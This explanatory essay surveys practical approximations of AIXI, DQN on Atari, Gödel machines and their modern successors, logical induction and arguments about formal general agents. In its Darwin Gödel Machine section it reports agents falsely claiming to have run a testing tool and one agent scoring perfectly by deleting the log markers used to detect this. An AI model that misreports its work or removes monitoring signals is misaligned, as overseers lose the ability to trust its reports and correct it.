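Nobody knows in advance which endings matter, so the algorithm mixes the predictions of every suffix tree up to a maximum depth $D$. Each tree starts with a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. Simple trees therefore start with more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. The number of trees grows from 2 at a maximum depth of one to 458,330 at a maximum depth of five. At a maximum depth of 96, which the agent used in five of its nine tests, the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits.

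The algorithm never has to list them. It keeps one large tree and stores a single weighted probability at each node $n$:

$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{count}}^n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}$$

The first term is the probability assigned to all the bits seen at this node, based on their counts. The second is the product of the weighted probabilities of two groups of those bits, split according to the bit one place further back. Averaging the two terms gives weight both to stopping at this node and to looking further back. At the root, the result equals the full weighted sum over all the trees. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so the time an update takes is proportional to $D$. At depth five, updating six nodes replaces running 458,330 separate models.

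To use this in an agent, Veness and colleagues wrote every action, observation and reward as a string of bits. A separate context tree predicts each bit of the next percept, using the agent's actions only as context.

### A planner that samples futures

In place of the full expectimax search, MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already proved itself in computer Go. To play close to optimally, the agent needed between 250 and 25,000 simulations before each move, depending on the task. Each simulation has four steps:

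1. Start from the real history $h$ and choose the action $a$ with the highest score under the formula below.
2. Draw a percept at random from the context trees' predictions, and continue choosing actions and drawing percepts in this way.
3. On reaching a history that no earlier simulation has visited, take random actions up to the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average reward of every history along the path.

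$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average total reward that has followed action $a$ so far. Dividing by the remaining horizon $m$ times the range of possible rewards, $\beta - \alpha$, puts it on a scale of length 1. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. $T$ counts visits, and the constant $C$ sets the bonus's size. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions without abandoning the others. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

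With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that full expectimax would give for the same predictor. During each simulation, the program also updates the context trees with the generated percepts, and it reverses those updates when the simulation ends. Like AIXI, the agent can therefore plan to gather information for later use.

### What the approximation leaves out

The largest sacrifice is replacing the class of all programs with suffix trees, which can only express rules that look back a limited number of bits. Solomonoff induction soon learns to predict the binary digits of π, but as far as anyone can tell, a suffix tree would predict them no better than chance, however much data it had.

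Suffix trees also have to split on past bits in order, starting with the most recent. To use the bit fifty places back, a tree must first split on the 49 bits after it, even if they are irrelevant. It then needs data for each of an enormous number of combinations of these bits. In the Pac-Man test, one cycle takes up 26 bits, so even a depth of 96 covers fewer than four cycles.

Veness and colleagues proved a narrower guarantee for environments whose rules never change and where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles. If the trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows only with the logarithm of time, so the error per cycle shrinks towards zero. If, in addition, no mistake is irreversible, the average reward should approach the best possible, though they say their argument for this isn't completely rigorous.

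Planning over the agent's whole lifetime was also infeasible, so they limited the horizon to between 2 and 12 cycles. Exploring brings little benefit within such a short horizon, so they had to add random actions during learning.

### Results on small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks, mostly standard problems in which it cannot see everything that matters. It started each task without knowing the rules. In the Tiger problem, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and reveals the right door 85% of the time.

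Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). After two reports that agree, the chance of being right rises to about 97%, and opening the other door gains about 6.7 points on average. The agent had to learn both the odds and the strategy from experience.

The table shows how much experience and thinking time the agent had when it came close to the best possible play on each of the eight smaller tasks. Rewards can't be compared between rows because each task has its own scoring.

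| Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
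| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The tic-tac-toe score is close to the maximum of 0.67 points per move, since a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves. In Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, the agent matched the best attainable average against this opponent (1/18, or about 0.056) within rounding, but it needed five million cycles.

On these tasks, MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two rival learning agents. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test suggests that the split would help predict reward. It learned quickly but ran slowly, and completed only 50,000 cycles in two days of training. Active-LZ predicts using a file-compression method and has its own guarantee, but it learned much more slowly. It could not run tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it had to go through all 19,683 possible boards in every cycle.

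The predictor accounts for most of the performance. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only possible next actions, scores barely changed on seven of the eight tasks. The exception was Extended Tiger, in which the agent hears the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. The simpler planner averaged −0.97 there, about what an agent would get by listening forever, while the tree search averaged 3.97. Veness and colleagues attribute the small differences on the other tasks to their modest choice of tasks, which depended more on an accurate model than on long plans.

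The ninth and largest task was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. In each cycle the agent received 16 bits instead of the screen. These described the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, the smell of food nearby and whether a power pill was active. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it was still improving with more experience and more search. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

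*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper by the same team, said that AIXI's generality could be "largely preserved". One program did handle mazes, poker and Pac-Man through the same interface without being told the rules, but it can learn a much narrower range of patterns than AIXI. In the longer paper, Veness and colleagues called it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real-world images or audio.

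### Adding human knowledge

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) improves the trees by letting them split on predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history, instead of the most recent bits. A tree can then split directly on "Is the infection rate rising?" without working through all the bits in between. The efficient weighting still works, and the resulting agent is called Φ-AIXI-CTW.

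Its main test, the largest problem any of these agents has handled, is to control an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them. Each person is in one of four stages of infection and has one of three levels of immunity, so the network has more than $10^{1200}$ possible states. The agent sees only test results, and many people go untested. In each cycle it can do nothing, quarantine some of the best-connected people or vaccinate a group of them. It loses points for positive tests and for the measures it takes, and earns a bonus for ending the epidemic.

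The agent, however, learned from selected predicates rather than the raw test results. The researchers generated 1,489 predicates about matters such as infection rates in parts of the network and recent actions, and a selection program picked out those that helped predict reward. With these, the agent learned to end epidemics early. It relied on quarantine when vaccines were weak and mostly vaccinated when they were strong. U-Tree and another rival method did not improve when given the same predicates.

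The agent's performance depended heavily on the choice of predicates. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues selected them with a random forest, a standard statistical method, the same agent did not improve at all. Even with the better selection, it kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, though further doses had no effect. The 1,489 predicates did not contain enough information to isolate that fact, so more experience could not have corrected the mistake.

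In the follow-up, *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), people can supply new predicates while the agent is running. The paper describes its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, as the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far. The agent mixes several models, each built from its own predicates, and weights them by how well they have predicted reward. A new model starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the whole mixture up to then, which gives it a fair chance against models with a longer record.

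The guarantee is now that the agent's estimates of future reward approach those of the best sequence of models that people have supplied, provided that the best model doesn't change too often. This guarantee is of little use if all the models are poor.

In the experiments, a program stood in for the human expert. Every 4,000 steps it replaced the weakest model with a new one, each time raising the share of useful predicates by five percentage points. DynamicHedgeAIXI learned faster than a version without the adjusted starting weights on both the epidemic and a small taxi-driving task. On rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates are enough, U-Tree was steadier. The main limitation, according to the paper, is the "transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert".

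### AIQI and faster software

Work in 2026 has reduced the computation these agents need but has not yet made them more capable. AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in February, uses the history to predict the total reward that would follow each action over a fixed number of steps, without modeling the environment or planning. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random.

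Kim and Lee proved that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best attainable value. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it never acts at random. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true odds of its future rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition in theory, but nothing ensures that a practical version based on context trees will.

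AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for making the right move ten times in a row, 0 for starting correctly and then making a mistake, and 0.2 for opening with any other move. If AIQI learns from the records of a player who completes the sequence only one in ten times after opening correctly, it will value the right opening at 0.1 and avoid it. An agent that models the game could learn the rules from the same records and play all ten moves correctly.

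AIQI-CTW, the practical version of AIQI, did better than MC-AIXI-CTW given the same computing time on three of the original tasks (rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid). The comparison tested computational efficiency more than learning ability. To keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000. They also limited MC-AIXI-CTW's search on the grid to 40 simulations per move, compared with the 500 used by Veness and colleagues. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play on these tasks with far more computation.

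A developer who goes by the name Noah reproduced the speed advantage with a library called InfoTheory, released in January (Noah, 2026, *Open-source AIT Software*) and given a major update in March. Noah (2026) reports in *Even better Open-source AIT Software* that the library's version of MC-AIXI-CTW runs 70 to 140 times as fast as a common Python version and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as a C++ version, and uses less memory than either. The library's AIQI-CTW is 5 to 10 times as fast as its MC-AIXI-CTW. In 18 trials of MC-AIXI-CTW, the library's version earned less reward than both older versions in 6, more than both in 5 and an amount in between in 7, so the extra speed doesn't seem to reduce reward.

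The documentation of InfoTheory also describes a way out of the restriction to context trees. Users can plug in a different predictor, including two types of neural network designed for language, as long as the program can restore its earlier state after a simulated future. Noah's reward comparisons cover only context trees, so they leave open how well a neural predictor would do in this role. (Other researchers have worked from the opposite direction and trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction.)

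### Neural networks on Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a deep Q-network, or DQN, that learned seven games from raw images. The games were for the Atari 2600, a console of the 1970s and 1980s. David Silver, one of the paper's seven authors, had also worked on MC-AIXI-CTW. The network's input was the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. The network estimated the future reward of every possible joystick action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate.

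The training rule compares each estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $Q$ is the network's estimate of future reward, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an action scores 1 point, the best next action has an estimated value of 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. The training program adjusts the network's weights to bring its earlier estimate closer to that target. It trains on random samples from the last million frames, because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order can make training unstable.

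After 10 million frames of training per game, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for every game. Veness and colleagues had chosen the tree depth, horizon and exploration rate separately for each task, so they tuned their agent more by hand, even though it was based on a more general theory.

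DQN had no guarantee comparable to theirs. Earlier research had shown that this kind of learning could diverge when combined with a neural network, meaning that the estimates never settle. Most of the field had therefore kept to simpler, linear methods with better guarantees. Mnih and colleagues reported that the known convergence proofs did not extend to their case, and they relied on experiments instead.

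The approach spread quickly. *Back to Basics* (2018) credits a 2015 *Nature* paper on the deep Q-network with popularising it. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well, and that a few games stayed difficult for years. A system published in 2020 succeeded on 57 games.

### Why one approach scaled further

The difference lies mainly in where the features come from, meaning the aspects of the input that a system uses to make its predictions.

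| | MC-AIXI-CTW | Φ-AIXI-CTW | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the predictor | Up to about 100 recent bits | Answers to selected yes-or-no questions | 28,224 pixel values |
| Where the features come from | Fixed: the most recent bits, in order | People supply them and a program selects | Training |
| Condition for accurate predictions | The recent bits determine the odds | The questions capture what matters | None known in advance |

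If MC-AIXI-CTW received Atari frames at one byte per pixel, a depth of 96 bits would cover twelve pixels of the previous frame. Deeper trees would take only proportionally more time per update, but they would need far more experience, even with faster software. The tree keeps separate counts for each sequence of recent bits, so the agent can use almost nothing it learns about a ball in one corner of the screen to predict a ball in another.

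The first layer of DQN's neural network applies the same small filters across the screen, so a filter that responds to a ball in one place responds to it everywhere. Training adjusts the filters to help predict reward, so nobody has to specify that balls matter. The network has only about 680,000 weights. To handle a harder problem, developers can enlarge it and train it on more data with the same learning rule, whereas extending an AIXI approximation requires finding a richer class of models that can still be mixed efficiently.

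DQN's designers did build some knowledge into it, however. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) examined how much of its success came from the network's structure. They designed simple, fixed features based on the same structural assumptions and combined them with a linear method. This produced results competitive with DQN's without learning the features. But the fixed features worked because people had studied what the network was doing on these particular games, and a new kind of input would have required people to design new features.

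## Do formal designs hide the hard part in a component they assume?

Formal designs largely do hide the hard part in a component they assume. AIXI's equation defines what a perfect predictor would compute, but weak predictors have limited the small agents based on it. The Gödel machine also relies on a theorem prover that did not exist when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the design in 2003. But a missing component is a serious objection only if nobody knows how to get it. By late 2026 AI systems could prove major theorems, so a component that once looked implausible now exists. It came from machine learning, however, and has not yet made a Gödel machine possible.

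### The argument

Critics of AIXI developed the component argument in online debates during the 2010s. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A formal design gives some component a task, such as predicting any computable environment, without explaining how to do it with a realistic amount of computing.
2. Doing that task well on a real machine takes most of what people mean by general intelligence.
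3. Dividing a problem into parts helps only if no part is as hard as the whole.
4. The design therefore brings general AI little closer.

AIXI's defenders accept that its equation gives no practical way to compute anything, but they deny that the remaining task is as hard as the original.

Critics have used a parody to dispute the claim that MC-AIXI-CTW is already a general AI, though a feeble one, and that engineers can do the rest. The parody proposes raising the dead by writing a loop that goes through every possible human brain, represented as a program, and runs each one. The loop would include everyone who ever died, so the rest is supposedly a matter of computing power. The critics' point is that someone can write a loop over all the possible ways of doing something without having any idea how to do it.

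The parody is unfair in one respect, because AIXI's loop contains a test and the parody's does not. The parody's loop would also run an enormous number of brains that never belonged to anybody, with no way to pick out the right ones, so it would fail even on an infinitely fast computer. AIXI drops every program that mispredicts what happens next, and given unlimited computing power and a sensible prior, it would learn a great deal. Hutter's contribution was to state this test, which nobody had done for a problem as open-ended as surviving in the wild.

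But practical researchers already had enough tests. In principle, a neural network could also be trained by a loop that tries every setting of the weights and keeps the one with the lowest error. For the network that learned Atari games, at 16 bits per weight, the number of settings has more than three million digits, yet training found good ones. Researchers' ingenuity went into avoiding the loop. They could have written it down at any time, but doing so would have taught them little.

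The critics imagined giving AIXI's equation to mathematics software that could run on every computer on Earth, and asking it for the next action. Brute force would fail, so the software would have to spot patterns without trying every program, learn tricks, and apply a theorem after reading it in a book. They concluded that the software would need to be far more intelligent than any human before the agent using it could match a chimpanzee.

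### The replies

Defenders answered that a predictor can be efficient without being clever. It must find good hypotheses with a reasonable amount of data and computing time, but it doesn't have to understand mathematics. Context tree weighting is a small example, since its efficiency comes from an algebraic shortcut that people found and wrote into the program. Brains are a larger example. Evolution produced chimpanzees and humans without solving any equations, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

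This refutes the claim about chimpanzees, at least for agents that only approximate AIXI. But mathematicians needed ingenuity to devise context tree weighting, which works only because suffix trees have a convenient structure, and brains took hundreds of millions of years of natural selection to evolve. Brains prove that a good enough predictor can run on modest hardware, which the critics never denied, but not that AIXI's equation helps anyone find one.

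A better reply is that AIXI turns a vague goal into a measurable one. People disagree about what would count as general intelligence, but they can run two sequence predictors on the same file and agree on which did better. If a predictor always gives the correct next character a probability of 1/4, its log loss is 2 bits per character, and a million characters compress to 250,000 bytes. If the probability is always 1/2, the loss is 1 bit per character, and the same text compresses to 125,000 bytes. Researchers can notice a one per cent gain on this measure and build on it.

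The critics responded that nobody needed AIXI for this, and they seem right. Most of machine learning consists of selecting the predictors that work and then using them, and the measure is older than the theory. Claude Shannon was estimating how well people predict English text, letter by letter, in 1951. Hutter added the claim that prediction, if it were general enough and joined to a planner, would be *sufficient* for general intelligence. That claim looks more interesting now than it did in the 2010s, when it was easy to dismiss as true but useless, because developers have since built very capable systems by starting from the prediction of text.

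Some defenders compared AIXI to a recipe that specifies the exact number of water molecules in a cake. No cook could count them, but a measuring cup comes close enough. Computers similarly approximate integrals by adding up a finite number of slices instead of an infinite number. The area under $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the trapezoid method gives 0.335 with 10 slices and 0.33335 with 100.

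Approximating the universal prior differs from approximating an integral because only the integral has a formula for the largest possible error. With that formula, anyone can work out in advance how many slices they need. For the universal prior, we can use log loss to tell which of two predictors is better on a given file, but not how far either one is from the ideal.

### When a reduction counts as progress

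Scientists often reduce one problem to another, so anyone making the component argument must distinguish useful reductions from empty ones. A reduction is useful if the remaining problem is well defined, weaker solutions to it are worth having, and those solutions can lead to stronger ones.

Powered flight is a case where assuming a missing component worked. In the early nineteenth century the English engineer George Cayley reduced it to a fixed wing that provides lift and an engine that pushes the wing through the air, but no engine of the time was light enough. Power per kilogram is easy to measure, though, and heavy engines were already useful in factories and ships, so engineers kept making them lighter. The critics of AIXI compared it instead to a hot-air balloon as a first step towards the Moon. A balloon rises only until the air around it is too thin to lift it further, so larger balloons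 would never reach the Moon.

AIXI's predictor is well defined, and even weak versions of it are useful, since simple predictors can compress files and correct spelling. The two sides disagree about how to get from these to much stronger predictors. Progress within AIXI's own theory looks limited, because each extra bit of program length doubles the search, and the direct approximations improved mainly when people found a richer class of models or supplied better tests for the prediction trees to use. Neural networks, which took a different approach, have gone much further. The reduction to prediction therefore identified a problem that turned out to be tractable, but the theory gave little help in solving it.

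One of the critics' points is now outdated. They observed that AI researchers had repeatedly presented a crude program as a small version of general AI that only needed to be scaled up, and that the scaling had never happened. It has since happened with neural networks, though these were not what the defenders had been recommending.

Even with a perfect predictor, AIXI's planner would still have to search an exponentially growing tree of futures. Sampling the futures, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, normally means trying each available action at least once. If an action is a ten-word sentence and the vocabulary has 1,000 words, there are $10^{30}$ actions to try. A good predictor can help by proposing the few sentences a competent speaker might choose. That makes the design more practical, but it also moves more of the agent's intelligence into the assumed component, as the critics would expect.

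### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine moves the difficulty from prediction to proof. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Two processes run side by side. One is ordinary software that acts in the world and collects reward, and it can be quite poor to begin with. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer's hardware, its current software, how it earns reward and whatever its designers know about the environment. The search is for a theorem of this form:

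$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

Here $u$ is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. As soon as the machine proves such a theorem, it installs the new code.

The right-hand side makes the condition stricter than it looks. Suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns 1 point per cycle. It finds a rewrite that takes 10 cycles to install, during which it earns nothing, and then earns 1.2 points per cycle. Switching would earn 1,188 points in total, compared with 1,000 for never changing. But if the machine could search for another 100 cycles and find a rewrite that earns 2 points per cycle, waiting would earn about 1,900. The machine should switch now only if the new code would also find the better rewrite, or if no such rewrite is within reach. To show that one of these holds, a valid proof must cover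 the machine's future searches.

In return, Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the definition of reward. A system that accepts any small improvement can get stuck with a design that is better than all similar designs but much worse than a very different one. A Gödel machine avoids this because it compares each rewrite with continuing to search before making it.

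The component argument applies fully here. A proof searcher that works through possible proofs one by one faces the same explosion in computing time as AIXItl, and one that avoids it would need the ability of an excellent mathematician. The axioms are a second assumed component, possibly harder to supply. Ordinary mathematics is enough to justify a rewrite that replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, since both return the same list and the new one takes fewer steps. But if a rewrite shortens the machine's answers because users prefer short ones, the proof needs an axiom about what users prefer. The only knowledge anyone has of this kind is statistical, and the formal system would have to include those statistics along with some account of when to trust them.

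A weak prover is also less useful in a Gödel machine than a weak predictor is in AIXI. An agent with a slightly better predictor usually acts slightly better. But a Gödel machine whose prover can't find any proof of the required kind never rewrites itself, however many easier theorems it proves.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in the Gödel machine's formal system. Schmidhuber acknowledged that these may include statements about useful rewrites, which the machine then could not approve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine is deciding whether to approve a successor that will act on whatever it proves. To trust the successor's proofs in general, the machine would have to prove that any action the successor proves to be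 good is in fact good. If both use the same formal system, the machine would have to prove within that system that the system's own proofs are reliable. But by Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

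### Tests in place of proofs

For two decades the Gödel machine remained a design on paper. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version was elusive until developers had powerful agents based on large language models. The best-known attempt, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), gets there by dropping the proof. Its system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. The agent is itself software, so it can edit its own code. Each round has four steps:

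1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that scored well and have produced few offspring.
2. Have the parent study its failures, propose a change to its own design and write a modified copy of itself.
3. Test the copy on a set of programming tasks.
4. Add the copy to the archive if it can still edit code, and discard it otherwise.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a change that looks useless at first may lead to a better agent several generations later. This gives some of the protection against dead ends that the Gödel machine gets from its theorem.

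After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were ones a good engineer might suggest, such as a tool for editing part of a file without rewriting all of it, or a routine that generates several solutions and picks the best.

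| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for keeping a change | A proof that switching beats waiting | The new agent can still edit code |
| Role of test scores | None | They affect which agents become parents |
| What it can rewrite | All of its code | The agent's code, but not the language model or the rules for choosing parents |
| Guarantee | Every change is worthwhile if the axioms are true | None |

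The missing guarantee matters in practice. The researchers noticed that agents sometimes falsely reported running a testing tool, so they gave the system the task of reducing this behaviour. They used special markers in the agent's logs to detect the false reports, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. A Gödel machine could make the same kind of mistake if its axioms defined reward as the detector's output, so a proof would not have fully solved the problem. But it would cover every situation the axioms describe, including cases that nobody thought to test.

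Other systems stay closer to the original design in some respects. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running and is meant to search the whole space of possible agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes that in this system and in Hyperagents, even the procedure for making modifications can be modified.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also in the survey, tries to judge whether a change will help in the long run, which is what the proofs were supposed to establish. An agent that does well on tests may be bad at producing improved versions of itself, so the system rates each agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its designers showed that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true clade rating would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The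 true rating is another component that nobody has, but unlike a proof, it can be usefully estimated from the descendants tested so far, and more tests give a better estimate.

These systems also depend on a component that their designs don't explain. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs a language model to write code, and it leaves that model unchanged throughout. By the standard of the component argument, its design hides the hard part at least as thoroughly as AIXI's does, but its developers could pay a company for access to the component. Few designs in any branch of engineering explain all their own parts, so the argument can't require that. It does show that a design's practical value depends on whether its parts are available.

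### Logical induction

Besides using proof or testing, a self-modifying machine could estimate how likely a mathematical claim is to be true before it has a proof. Ordinary probability theory can't provide these estimates, because it assigns a probability of one to every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016).

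Their method resembles a betting market. Every day the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing number of mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The traders are simple programs that buy and sell shares according to the prices. The prices count as reasonable beliefs if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

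Under this condition, the prices of a statement and its opposite must come to add up to one. If they cost 0.9 together, a trader could buy both and be sure of making 0.1. Or suppose the algorithm keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.2, for digits too far along to calculate in time. A trader who sells them all will gain 0.1 per share on average, so the price must fall towards 0.1, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits. And if a pattern holds for a long series of statements, each taking longer to prove than the last, the algorithm learns to give the next one a high price well before it could finish the proof.

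Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs, in a precise sense. This may offer a way around Löb's theorem, which limits only what a system can prove about its own proofs. A machine might not need certainty about its successor if it could be 99% confident in it.

Every part of this design is computable. The algorithm adds traders to the market one at a time from a list of all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined bets make almost no money. A theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorems about its long-run behaviour put no useful limit on how long that behaviour takes to appear.

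The component argument needs restating here, because Garrabrant and colleagues assume no missing part. But all the mathematical insight is in the traders, and the algorithm gets good traders only by going through every possible one. AIXItl gets good programs in the same way. A market with a few hundred traders might well run on an ordinary computer, but somebody would have to choose the traders, and the market would pick up only the patterns they could exploit. MC-AIXI-CTW makes much the same trade-off by using suffix trees instead of all programs.

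### Theorem provers in 2026

It is no longer reasonable to call the Gödel machine's prover implausible, though it was in 2003 and even in 2014. By late 2026, AI systems had written computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), and of the classification of finite simple groups, as Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

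In both cases people had found a proof first, but AI systems have also proved major theorems that were open.

These systems come close to the mathematics software that the critics of AIXI imagined. They use published theorems, pick up techniques and find arguments without trying every possible one. The critics were right that such software would become highly capable before anyone built a formal general agent around it, but wrong if they meant that it would remain impossible to build.

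The provers came from machine learning, and no theorem guarantees that they will find a proof or that their informal reasoning is sound. This would matter little for a Gödel machine, because a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An unreliable prover can waste time, but a correct checker will reject its invalid proofs. A designer could therefore replace Schmidhuber's exhaustive search with a trained network and keep the guarantee about rewrites. The design would then be part neat and part scruffy, with a trained network proposing proofs and a formal rule determining which ones to accept.

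The harder problem is writing down the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. But "the new code will earn more reward than the old code" has no exact meaning until someone has formally described the code, the computer, the environment and the reward. Nobody can formally describe the environment of a machine that deals with people. And if the machine is a trained network, a rewrite may change billions of weights at once, with no short description of what any of them do. A prover can't make up for a missing description, however good it is at mathematics.

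AIXItl avoids part of this difficulty. Its proofs concern expected reward under the universal mixture, which is a mathematical object, so they need no axioms about the actual world. A strong theorem prover could replace the infeasible check of every possible proof. But AIXItl requires that a program never overestimate its expected reward on any history, and a trained network that estimates well most of the time would fail that condition. The programs that pass most easily make uselessly cautious estimates, such as always predicting a reward of zero.

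A modest Gödel machine may now be feasible if it is allowed only rewrites that give the same outputs in fewer steps. It would need no axioms about users or the weather, and the theorem provers of 2026 could probably handle many of the proofs. It would make its own software faster with complete reliability, but it would not learn anything new about the world, because it could not make any rewrite that changed its behaviour.

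## Would people able to build such components put them to nearer uses first?

People who could build strong predictors and planners mostly put them to other uses, and nobody has yet built a useful formal general agent. Several of these people had worked on AIXI. But they did not give up on general AI, and the products their companies sold helped pay for that work. The incentive argument was useful for predicting which methods would attract talent, but not how soon general AI would come.

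For example, anyone who had the modest Gödel machine's program for speeding up software could sell it to any company with a large computing bill. Using the program only to speed up the agent that contains it would waste most of its value.

### The argument in steps

Critics of AIXI made the points of the incentive argument piecemeal in online debates during the 2010s. Put together, they give this reconstruction:

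1. A strong predictor or optimiser is valuable on its own. It can compress data, design an aircraft wing or route the wires on a microchip.
2. These uses need much less than a general agent needs, so weaker versions of the component pay off years earlier.
3. Able researchers and their funders therefore turn to these uses first.
4. A formal general agent would have to compete with mature tools at every job, so it comes late or never.

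A nearer use such as wing design requires less learning, because engineers already know the equations of airflow and have written simulators that solve them. An optimiser can propose a shape, get its drag from the simulator and try again, without having to discover any physics. An agent like AIXI starts with no knowledge of physics and would spend most of its effort learning what engineers already know. The critics concluded that the complete agent would be less valuable than its components.

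The nearer uses also make small improvements valuable. A company that spends $10 million a year storing data would save about $100,000 a year with a compressor that made its files one per cent smaller. The same improvement in the predictor of MC-AIXI-CTW might make the agent slightly better at Pac-Man.

Wing design is a favourable example for the critics because it has a simulator and a single number to minimise. Most paid work has neither. Suppose there are 1,000 small office tasks, each worth $1 million to automate, and a specialised system for any one of them costs $2 million to develop. Nobody would build these systems. But a general system that could do all 1,000 tasks and cost $500 million would be worth twice its price. Generality would then have a near-term use, and developers would have an incentive to build it.

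The result depends on the cost of adding one more task. If developers could build each specialised system for $100,000, all 1,000 would cost $100 million, and the general system would be a poor investment.

### Services in place of a single agent

The published argument closest to the incentive argument relies on that cost falling. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would naturally take the form of many services, such as translating, designing spacecraft or caring for patients, and that one of these services would be developing new ones. He contrasted this with the usual picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that keeps improving itself and pursues goals in the world.

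Drexler argued that an agent that can improve itself must already contain a system that is good at developing AI. That system would be useful before the agent had the wider skills needed to model the world and carry out large plans, so its developers would naturally apply it to the research they were already doing. They would have no good reason to confine it to an agent, since engineers generally prefer separate components that they can test, replace and check against one another. No single service needs every skill, either. Drexler therefore called the practical incentives for building AGI agents "surprisingly weak".

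He also rejected the idea that stronger optimisation makes a system more likely to stray from its task. He argued that a component optimised for a narrow job would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because it would waste as little computing as possible on anything else.

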